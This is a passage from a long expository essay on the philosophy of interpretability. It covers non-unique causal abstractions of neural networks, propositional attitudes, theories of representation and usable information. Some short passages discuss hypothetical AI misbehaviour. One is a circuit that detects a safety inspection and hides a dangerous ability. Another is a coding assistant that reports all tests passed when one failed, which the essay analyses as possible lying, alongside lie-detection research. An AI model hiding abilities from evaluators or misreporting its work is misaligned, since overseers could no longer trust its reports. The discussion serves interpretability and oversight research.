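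The translation does this by including its own copy of the AND calculation. When a changes, translating back computes a matching value for h2. A linear translation can't do that because it can only take weighted sums. The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same flip value, so swapping that value between them must change nothing. Under a linear translation, bringing in the value from (1, 0) must therefore shift the output by the same amount for both. But under the flipping story, the output must rise by 1 for one of them and fall by 1 for the other.

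*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this trick works very generally. A translation with a perfect score exists for any algorithm that gives the right outputs, provided that the network does its task, the possible inputs can be listed (as strings of text can), and the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Different inputs must also produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must have some activations that would lead to each possible output. Because the activations identify the input, the translation can look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can pick any activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The proof doesn't cover the two-neuron XOR network because that network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations.

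A translation can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some by training them. In one task, a model has to continue a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models checks the order in which the names appear. With non-linear translations, this algorithm scored 100% on untrained Pythia models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that can't do the task, which the theorem does not guarantee.

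Some results count against the most pessimistic reading. The translation failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training, so it had partly memorised its examples. Linear translations did much better on trained models than on random ones, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into an argument that the model encodes information linearly.

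### Rocks and walls

Philosophers met this problem decades earlier when asking what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the machine alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its state during the first second A, its state during the next second B, and so on. Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program.

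David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. A system implements a program only if it would also have moved to the right state from other starting points and with other inputs. Chalmers conceded that this isn't enough, since a rock containing a clock and a dial would satisfy it for simple machines without inputs. He therefore added that the state of a serious program has several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system.

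Sutter and colleagues' theorem closely resembles Putnam's argument, although they don't discuss it. Putnam's argument assumes that the rock never repeats a state, and the theorem assumes that the network never gives two inputs the same activations. In both cases, whoever writes the lookup table does the computing, and the distinct states serve as its entries.

Chalmers's reply also shows where the network case is harder. His first requirement concerns what would have happened under other conditions. Interchange interventions test this, and the trained translations pass. His second requirement resembles a rule in an older, stricter form of causal abstraction, which assigns each variable its own neurons, with no overlap. Researchers relaxed that rule because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. A translation may now recode the activations first and then divide them into separate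 parts. If any recoding is allowed, requiring separate parts does little to constrain the translation, which can again be a lookup table.

A network is still a better candidate for computing something than a rock is. It takes real inputs and gives right answers without anyone having to label its states, so the dispute is only about what happens between input and output.

### What an experiment can settle

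He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked a narrower question: which claims about a mechanism can a finite number of experiments establish? Their answer depends on a quantity D*, the information distance from the actual mechanism θ to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false:

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(a; θ, θ′)

Here a is a kind of experiment, such as an intervention, and w(a) is the share of trials spent on it. θ′ ranges over all mechanisms for which the claim is false. The "min" is strictly an infimum, since there may be no single nearest mechanism. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial gives on average for θ over θ′. D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter picks the best mix of experiments.

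If D* is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim, even if it is true. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish a true claim in the end, and that wrongly asserts a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions. With α at 5% the logarithm is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300.

Suppose someone claims that an XOR network counts its inputs, and that the only alternative is the network that takes differences. If an experimenter can try only the four ordinary inputs, the two networks respond identically and D* is 0. If the experimenter can also try (0.5, 0.5), one trial is enough to tell them apart. Whether the claim can be established therefore depends on what the experimenter is allowed to do as well as on the network.

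He and colleagues also measured how much mechanisms vary among networks that behave the same. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when copied in from another run, made the network follow that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

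In language models they counted attention heads, on the same kind of names task that Sutter and colleagues used. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, trained with the same recipe from different random starting points, needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed two heads and some needed three. Their accuracy was between 98.9% and 99.8%. These results compare different networks rather than different accounts of one network, but they show that nobody can settle how one model works by pointing to another that behaves the same.

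He and colleagues then tested the theory on seven instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims in advance, each that a set of no more than a certain number of heads is enough for a task, and predicted a range for how many interventions it would take to establish each one. They established 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The common practice of estimating a circuit's success on a batch of prompts did much worse. With 100 prompts, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

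The amount of testing a claim needs depends heavily on its form. One working pair of heads is enough to show that two heads can suffice, but showing that at least three are needed requires ruling out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

These results are compatible with everything Méloux and colleagues found. "At most two heads are enough" remains true even if ten different pairs are enough, and it leaves open what algorithm the heads carry out. To get certainty, He and colleagues claim less than a full explanation. Their framework also helps with the three descriptions of the XOR network, because D* compares mechanisms rather than descriptions. The three agree on what the network would do in every possible state, so no experiment could favour one, and there is no hidden fact for experiments to miss.

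### Living with several accounts

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several valid explanations may not be a problem. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any account that lets them do it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

This is right for accounts that agree everywhere, such as the three for XOR, but risky for accounts that have only agreed on the cases tested so far. The flipping story gives the right output for every ordinary input, but an engineer who believed it and removed h3 to stop the flipping would change nothing. Two accounts of why a model refuses harmful requests might likewise agree on every prompt in a test set and disagree about the next one. Before accepting both, one should look for a case where they differ, and the bound from He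 and colleagues suggests how long the search might take.

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to restrict which translations are allowed. They advise using linear translations if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise they advise weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so. Restricting translations in this way means assuming something about how networks represent things, which is part of what researchers hoped to find out. Several accounts can also still pass the tests. All three descriptions of the XOR network are linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements using an even narrower kind of translation, from groups of individual neurons. Preferring the simplest account still left them with more than one.

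A better rule may be to count the translation as part of the explanation. The rescued flipping story then has to include the copy of AND inside its translation, which makes it longer than OR − AND without explaining anything more. Proof length already works somewhat like this, because the program's running time includes every calculation that the explanation relies on. Testing on new kinds of input also helps, since a lookup table usually fails on inputs it has no entry for, as Sutter and colleagues' translation did with new names.

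Others look for what the surviving accounts share. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. For modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, researchers had distinguished "clock" networks from "pizza" networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same abstract algorithm in both. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at regular intervals, and together the groups pick out the answer. The two kinds of network still differ in their details, so whether they work the same way depends on how abstractly they are described.

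Looking for common ground can also leave too little, because accounts that disagree about the algorithm may share only the input-output behaviour that was already known. In the group-multiplication dispute, Wu and colleagues made progress by combining the two accounts. They needed the properties from both, and also had to describe how the neurons fit together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend uniqueness outright. They hold that a trained network contains an *ur-explanation*, the idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one. In an appendix, they support this view by adapting the "no miracles" argument about science, citing Putnam. Scientific theories make successful new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so the theories are probably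 close to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue similarly that because networks predict new data well, their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer and survives interventions, it probably corresponds to the network's ur-explanation.

The conclusion includes the claim that ur-explanations are unique, but no step of the argument supports that claim. An account's success is at most a reason to think it is roughly true. If 159 placements are equally successful, the argument supports all of them equally.

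For a given input, a network has only one complete record of its calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" but agree that it is rarely a good one.

Uniqueness is easier to defend if accounts that translate into one another by simple rules are treated as the same account. Count − 2·AND and OR − AND would then be two ways of writing one explanation, just as a distance can be written in miles or kilometres, and the flipping story would be a different, false explanation. But nobody yet has a principled way to decide how much calculation a translation can involve before it is more than a change of units.

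## Inner workings described as beliefs, goals and reasons

All three exact descriptions of the XOR network leave out that its inputs stand for two switches on a staircase and its output for a lamp, which its user would probably mention first. People usually explain one another by what they think and want. If Sam is waving a book, a neuroscientist could describe the state of Sam's brain, but most people would rather hear that Sam has seen a fly and wants to swat it. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses this example to argue that both explanations are good and that they don't compete. If people want the second kind of explanation for AI systems too, the inner workings worth knowing are what a system represents, believes and aims at, and the machinery matters mainly because it implements them.

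### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025) develops this idea in the most detail in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He reserves "interpretability" for explanations aimed at theorists and uses "explainability" for those aimed at users and the public. Behavioural interpretability studies a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies its internals. Mechanistic researchers may look for algorithms or for representations, which are internal states that stand for something. Those who study representations may look for concepts, such as *cat*, or for propositional attitudes.

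A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain today. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of one in four. An explanation needs both the proposition and the attitude. Someone who knows only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

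Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are stored, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He expects a neural network's activations to encode the active ones and its weights to encode the stored ones. He uses "attitude" broadly and doesn't require the system to have a mind, so even a thermostat counts as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and having the goal of making it 70.

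The project has a precedent in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, using only facts about behaviour. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including weights, activations and history, and adds relevant facts about the environment. Nobody could solve Lewis's problem in practice, because nobody has all the facts about Karl's brain, but researchers have nearly all of the computational facts about a neural network.

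The result would be a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Such a log can't be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and so has infinitely many beliefs. The log would have to list only active attitudes, or answer queries. Chalmers would also like it to link each attitude to the earlier ones that were reasons for it, and to name the mechanism responsible.

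### How close existing methods come

One method seems to find and even change a language model's beliefs. Meng and colleagues, whose 2022 study Chalmers discusses, scrambled a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time and found that a middle layer was especially important for bringing "Paris" back. When researchers altered that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the Eiffel Tower, as a person who believed the tower was in Rome could. The method also works on only one fact at a time, and the researcher has to choose that fact in advance.

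Probes have produced better evidence in artificial settings. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black discs and which held white. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network chose moves that suited the new one. Training a probe, though, requires knowing which propositions are true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most subjects. Each proposition also usually needs its own probe. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this by using separate probes for names, for countries, and for which name went with which country, then combining the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

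Sparse autoencoders can find contents that nobody anticipated, but they mostly list concepts. If features for *Australia* and *hot* are both active, the list doesn't show whether the model represents Australia as hot. Some features may not be concepts. A "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters someone, but people often flatter others without thinking about flattery.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. This text comes closest to a log in form, because it already consists of sentences and often includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers objects that it can misstate why the model gave its answer, that it probably leaves out important attitudes, and that the method can't be used on systems that don't reason this way. Decoders that turn activations directly into text are one attempt to cover those systems. None of the four methods reliably distinguishes goals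 from beliefs.

### Vehicles and contents

Anyone writing a log entry has to distinguish a vehicle (the internal state) from its content (what it stands for), which is difficult because researchers use "feature" for both. Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are contents. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions inside the network.

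Researchers might know exactly which neurons in an image classifier lead to the label "dog" and still not know whether those neurons represent dogs or fluffy things. They might also have good evidence that a model represents dogs without having found where it does so.

### What fixes the content

Philosophers have mostly argued about this question using the example of a frog. A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and in the wild this usually catches food. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

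The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this answer leaves no room for error. If a dark pellet triggers the frog's state, then the state represents pellets, among other things, and the frog was right about the pellet. Yet many philosophers think that something must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation.

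Another answer is that a state's content depends on what the state leads to. The frog's state leads to snapping and swallowing, so it seems to represent something to eat. Chalmers notes that theories based on use handle abstract concepts such as addition better than causal theories do, but often leave content indeterminate. For example, the frog's behaviour fits "fly", "food" and "thing worth snapping at" equally well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a related answer for networks, in which a group of neurons gets its content from the variable whose causal role it plays in a more abstract model.

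A third family of theories, called teleological, says that what a state represents depends on function, usually meaning what evolution selected something to do. Even supporters of these theories disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan says it represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food to catch. Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that frogs' visual systems have never been able to detect nutrition, so evolution can't have selected them for that ability.

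| What fixes the content | What the frog's state represents | Is it an error to snap at a dark pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Its causes | Anything that triggers it | No, and nothing else would be either |
| Its use | Something to eat, or another content that fits the behaviour | Probably |
| Its function, for Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Its function, for Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No, but snapping at an experimenter's hand is, as brain-damaged frogs do |

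Neural networks don't evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is also a selection process. They propose that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the network's errors during training.

The same disagreement applies to Google's image classifier, which had learned to associate dumbbells with arms. Suppose someone was holding every dumbbell in its training pictures. By Millikan's reasoning, the internal state that leads to the label "dumbbell" represents dumbbells, because the label was correct only when there was one, and the state is in error if an arm alone triggers it. By Neander's reasoning, the state might represent the combined shape of arm and dumbbell, because that is what the network learned to detect. The two accounts agree on which pictures trigger the state but differ on which of the network's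 responses are errors, and more tests on the network wouldn't settle that.

Experiments can still rule out some accounts of what a system represents. Li and colleagues could not read the Othello board with linear probes, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) succeeded by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Grzankowski compares this with the increasingly specific experiments that narrowed down what toads represent.

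Theories based on selection also make content depend on history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses "Swampman", an imaginary being exactly like an ordinary person but with no past. On a strict selection theory, his thoughts are about nothing. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained network, the two networks would perform the same computations, but only the trained one would represent anything. That is hard to accept if we describe contents to explain what a system does now. Researchers who combine probes with interventions avoid the problem, because both methods examine the network as it is now.

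### The argument for looking inside

Grzankowski argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence about whether a system thinks or understands. He is replying to Bubeck and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. He says psychologists can use such tests on children and crows because evolution and brain research give them reason to expect similar processes inside. They have no such reason with a language model trained on huge amounts of internet text.

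A system that appears to have beliefs, goals and reasons could be a mimic. A century ago, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reading unintended cues from people who knew the answer. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and passes any conversational test by looking up its replies. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without knowing what "coconut" refers to.

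Drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, Grzankowski says that in thinking, an internal state has its effects *because* of what it means. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs reliably when there is fruit overhead. If the animal gets fruit whenever that state makes it reach up, learning strengthens the link between the state and reaching, so the state comes to control reaching because it indicates fruit. Training could similarly lead a network's internal states to control its behavior because of what they indicate.

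He applies this standard to two networks. GPT-2 small can complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary" when both names appear earlier in the text. Wang and colleagues (2022) found a circuit that does this by discarding any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Grzankowski considers this to be pattern matching, because nothing in the circuit concerns giving. He thinks the Othello network may show a real spark of intelligence, because it seems to use its representation of the board to choose moves.

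These cases show how much looking inside can add, but behavioural evidence is sometimes enough. Investigators exposed Clever Hans with a behavioural experiment, in which they changed who asked the questions and whether that person knew the answer. Block's machine, which nobody could build, would pass any such experiment, but only because he stipulates that it has an answer for everything.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

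Some philosophers deny that a belief must be a particular thing inside a system. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its actions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included planning a Valentine's Day party. The character had many conversations during the day, and little connected them except the goal of holding the party.

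On these views, a system's attitudes need not each correspond to a separate internal state. One reason is that a finite system can have infinitely many beliefs of the form "*p* or *q*" but can't have a separate internal state for each. Chalmers agrees that a network can have attitudes without being built around them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs in this sense predict what models do. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the other thirteen asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z* between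 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability *p* of "yes" had to follow

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β · log( z / (1 − z) )

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is essential. With a flexible enough formula, one number can encode any behaviour at all, just as a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit a network.

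Some prompts presented the same choice in different ways. One told the model to say yes if the probability was above a third, and another offered a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that puts the probability at 0.4 and aims for the best average result should say yes to both. The most capable models came close to this, while weaker ones often required a higher probability to say yes when the choice was called a bet. When Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some answers and used it to predict the others, they ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions still worked well for wordings and subjects not used to fit the formula.

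This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behavior, at least for simple decisions under uncertainty. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. Block's lookup machine could pass their test, and an interpretationist would then have to either accept that it has beliefs or add a requirement about its internal workings.

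If the interpretationists are right, researchers could search a network for the neuron or direction that holds some belief and find nothing, even though the belief is real. Looking inside would still be useful, because people often want to know how a system would act in situations nobody has tried.

### What an explanation has to add

An explanation in terms of attitudes has to specify what the states are about and how some of them give reasons for others. In the chess example, a circuit diagram might show that two states together cause a third. From the log, a reader also learns that one is the goal of winning, another is the judgment that Qf8 wins, and the third is an intention that makes sense given both. Researchers can test this by altering the network so that it judges a different move to be the winning one. The intention should then switch to that move.

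A complete circuit diagram can leave out what the circuit's parts represent. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each detect something and then withhold information. The first detects a safety inspection and hides a dangerous ability. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third detects descriptions of chest pain and sends the user to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. Their diagrams could look identical. A developer would want to remove only the first circuit, but can't identify it without knowing what the parts represent.

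Grzankowski gives a similar example in which two mortgage models reject every Hispanic applicant. One responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to match ethnicity perfectly, while the other represents ethnicity and uses it. He thinks both should be shut down, but only the second implements racism.

The content of a thought may depend on facts outside the system. Hilary Putnam argued that if the oceans on another planet held a different liquid that looked and behaved like water, a person there with the same internal states as someone here would be thinking about that liquid rather than water. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which works on both planets.

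He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of attitudes, but he objects that it leaves out *why* the system acted and that people may be unable to follow it.

### When a false statement is a lie

Suppose a coding assistant reports that every test passed when one failed. On the usual philosophical definitions, which Williams and colleagues summarise, someone lies by asserting a falsehood they don't believe, and deceives by intentionally causing another person to have a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve false statements that aren't lies. The assistant might have made a mistake because other software had deleted the failure message. It might have interpreted the request as asking for a sample report. Or it might have represented the test as failed and asserted the opposite.

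In each case, a circuit diagram could trace every step from the prompt to the false sentence. But the diagram would settle the question only if someone could also say which state represents the failed test, whether the system treats it as true that the test failed, and whether the system is making an assertion. Calling the report deception would also require evidence of a goal.

Early work on lie detection looked only for the model's belief. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and described this as extracting the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that such classifiers often failed on new kinds of statement, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark (2024) then built new datasets and used interventions to check whether the model uses such states. Herrmann and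 Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief that a state can meet to varying degrees, so there may be no definite answer to whether some false statements were lies.

Someone who sees beliefs as patterns in behaviour could instead question the assistant in other ways and compare its answers with the report. The MASK benchmark for lying relies on the assumption that this kind of questioning can reveal a model's beliefs, and results from Smolin and Wilder support the assumption for capable models. But they also found that beliefs shift as a model reasons. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which round came before. A fresh copy of the assistant may therefore not share the belief the original had when it wrote the report, so the questions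 should continue from the original conversation.

One can also drop the requirement of belief and call any persistently misleading output deceptive. Williams and colleagues point out that this removes the reason to look inside the system to detect deception. The definition may be good enough for a user who only needs to know whether to trust the assistant. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to repair the assistant, because restoring a deleted message won't fix an assistant that had the message and misreported it.

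## The difference between being able to inspect and being able to understand

Even if researchers agreed on what a system's inner workings are, they would still have to decide what counts as having access to them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who has intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. The interceptor can look at every character. The messages contain the opponent's plans, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an interceptor with an ordinary computer can't. Even an interceptor who breaks the code and reads that troops will cross a river on Tuesday may not know why, or what the troops would do if the bridge were down.

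Access to the inner workings of an AI system has the same four grades:

- *Permission*: the reader may look at the weights, activations or code.
- *Presence*: a reader with unlimited time and computing power could work out the answer from them.
- *Extraction*: this particular reader can work it out.
- *Understanding*: the reader sees how the facts fit together, and so can deal with cases they haven't met before.

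Being allowed to inspect part of a system doesn't guarantee that it contains the information you need. For example, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's reasoning, but the model's weights held no trace of the bug. Humphreys defines a process as opaque to someone who doesn't know every relevant element of it. This definition leaves open whether extracting those elements is enough to know them.

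### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much being able to inspect a system helps people understand it. They used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They could check each result because engineers already know how the chip works.

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that make other parts of the chip carry it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores). The arithmetic part contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, built largely from one-digit adders. These are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

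Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map could run the original video games and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip while it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They also disabled each transistor in turn to see which games would still start.

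| Analysis | What it found | What it got wrong or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, and 1,560 stopped all three games | Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that aren't specific to any game |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the screen | A few closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
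| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator (the register that holds results) | It linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
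| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing | How the chip uses those signals to process instructions |

Some of these results are correct, but they don't explain the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. The damage experiment could even mislead researchers. Disabling any of the other 385 transistors stopped one or two of the games, so a researcher might think they had found a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

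Jonas and Kording mention two practical standards for understanding a system. One is being able to repair it when it breaks, and the other is being able to describe a part's inputs, outputs and operation so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. Nothing in the table would let an engineer build a replacement decoder. The simulation reproduces the chip's behaviour, but it doesn't amount to understanding either, because building it took only a map of the connections and knowledge of how a single transistor works.

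People can understand the chip, since a small team designed it and students learn how such processors work. The study also doesn't rule out reaching that understanding through experiments. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game and didn't choose inputs that would isolate one operation. They think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also think the right hypothesis about a system's structure would be fairly easy to test, if someone had it. Researchers use interchange interventions to test such hypotheses about neural networks, but they have to think of a hypothesis first, such as that the network contains an adder.

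### What a particular reader can extract

The usual measure of how much information X contains about Y is mutual information. It measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an ideal reader who can do any calculation. To that reader, an encrypted message is as informative as the decrypted text.

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f is a rule that takes a value x and gives a probability, f[x](y), to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the average surprise of the best permitted reader:

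H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

As with D*, the "min" is strictly an infimum. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers who don't see X. *Usable information* is the difference between the two:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the four inputs of the XOR network are equally likely and V contains only linear readers. A linear reader computes a weighted sum plus a constant and turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and higher totals give higher probabilities. With nothing to read, its best prediction is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the output.

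Seeing x1 and x2 doesn't help. The reader would need low totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for any weights, the first two totals have the same sum as the last two. Any gain on some inputs is offset by losses on others, so the reader still does best by answering 50% every time. The raw inputs therefore give it 1 − 1 = 0 bits. From the hidden layer, it can compute h1 − 2·h2, which is the output itself, and scale the total up to get arbitrarily close to certainty. The hidden layer therefore gives it 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

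The same calculation can be done for a reader who wants to know x1:

| What the reader wants to know | What the reader sees | Ordinary information | Usable by linear readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the inputs | x1 and x2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| XOR of the inputs | h1 and h2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| x1 | x1 and x2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| x1 | h1 and h2 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Processing data can create usable information, as the hidden layer does for XOR, but it can never increase the ordinary information the data contains about something else. The same layer loses half a bit of information about x1, because (0, 1) and (1, 0), which account for half the cases, produce identical activations.

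What counts as accessible therefore depends on the reader. A reader who can also multiply gets the full bit from the raw inputs, because XOR equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a network can hold a lot of information about something in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable. So an interpretability tool can make something accessible without adding any information, by doing a calculation its user can't.

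A system can contain usable information without anyone understanding it. Usable information is measured with the best rule in V, even if nobody has found that rule, and people can often follow rules they would never have discovered. Someone also has to choose Y in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) removes that requirement by measuring how much structure, as opposed to randomness, an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. But even someone who predicts well may not know how the system works. For example, the chip's transistors that track brightness contain usable information about it but don't control the brightness.

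### Following the steps and seeing the point

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that simulatability, a person's ability to work through a model's calculations in reasonable time, could be judged by either the size of the model or the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree might have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows a single path through them. By either measure, the type of model doesn't determine whether a person can work through it, and a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

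Creel objects that tracing one path doesn't make a whole model transparent. Creel adds that in all but the smallest networks, even someone who can trace every neuron's response would find it hard to predict an outcome without tracing each step.

The XOR network is small enough to avoid this problem. As long as neither input is negative, its output depends only on their sum, s. The output equals s until s reaches 1, and after that it equals 2 − s. Someone who can only follow the steps has to redo the calculation for every input, but someone who has noticed this pattern can tell at once that (0.9, 0.9) gives 0.2 and that raising either input would lower the output further.

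This fits the philosopher Henk de Regt's proposal that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) quotes de Regt on this point.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks have been explainable all along. In their example, someone could explain how a network classified a mammogram by listing the values in the image, every relevant weight, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises by deduction, which is enough on one standard account of scientific explanation. A million more premises would make the explanation harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation.

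They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation might cover one patient instead of all of them, approximate the original, or use more familiar terms, for example by replacing a variable "v" with "radiologically white tissue". In the XOR network, the nine numbers and the arithmetic are an explanation, and "the output rises until the inputs add up to 1, then falls" is an interpretation of it.

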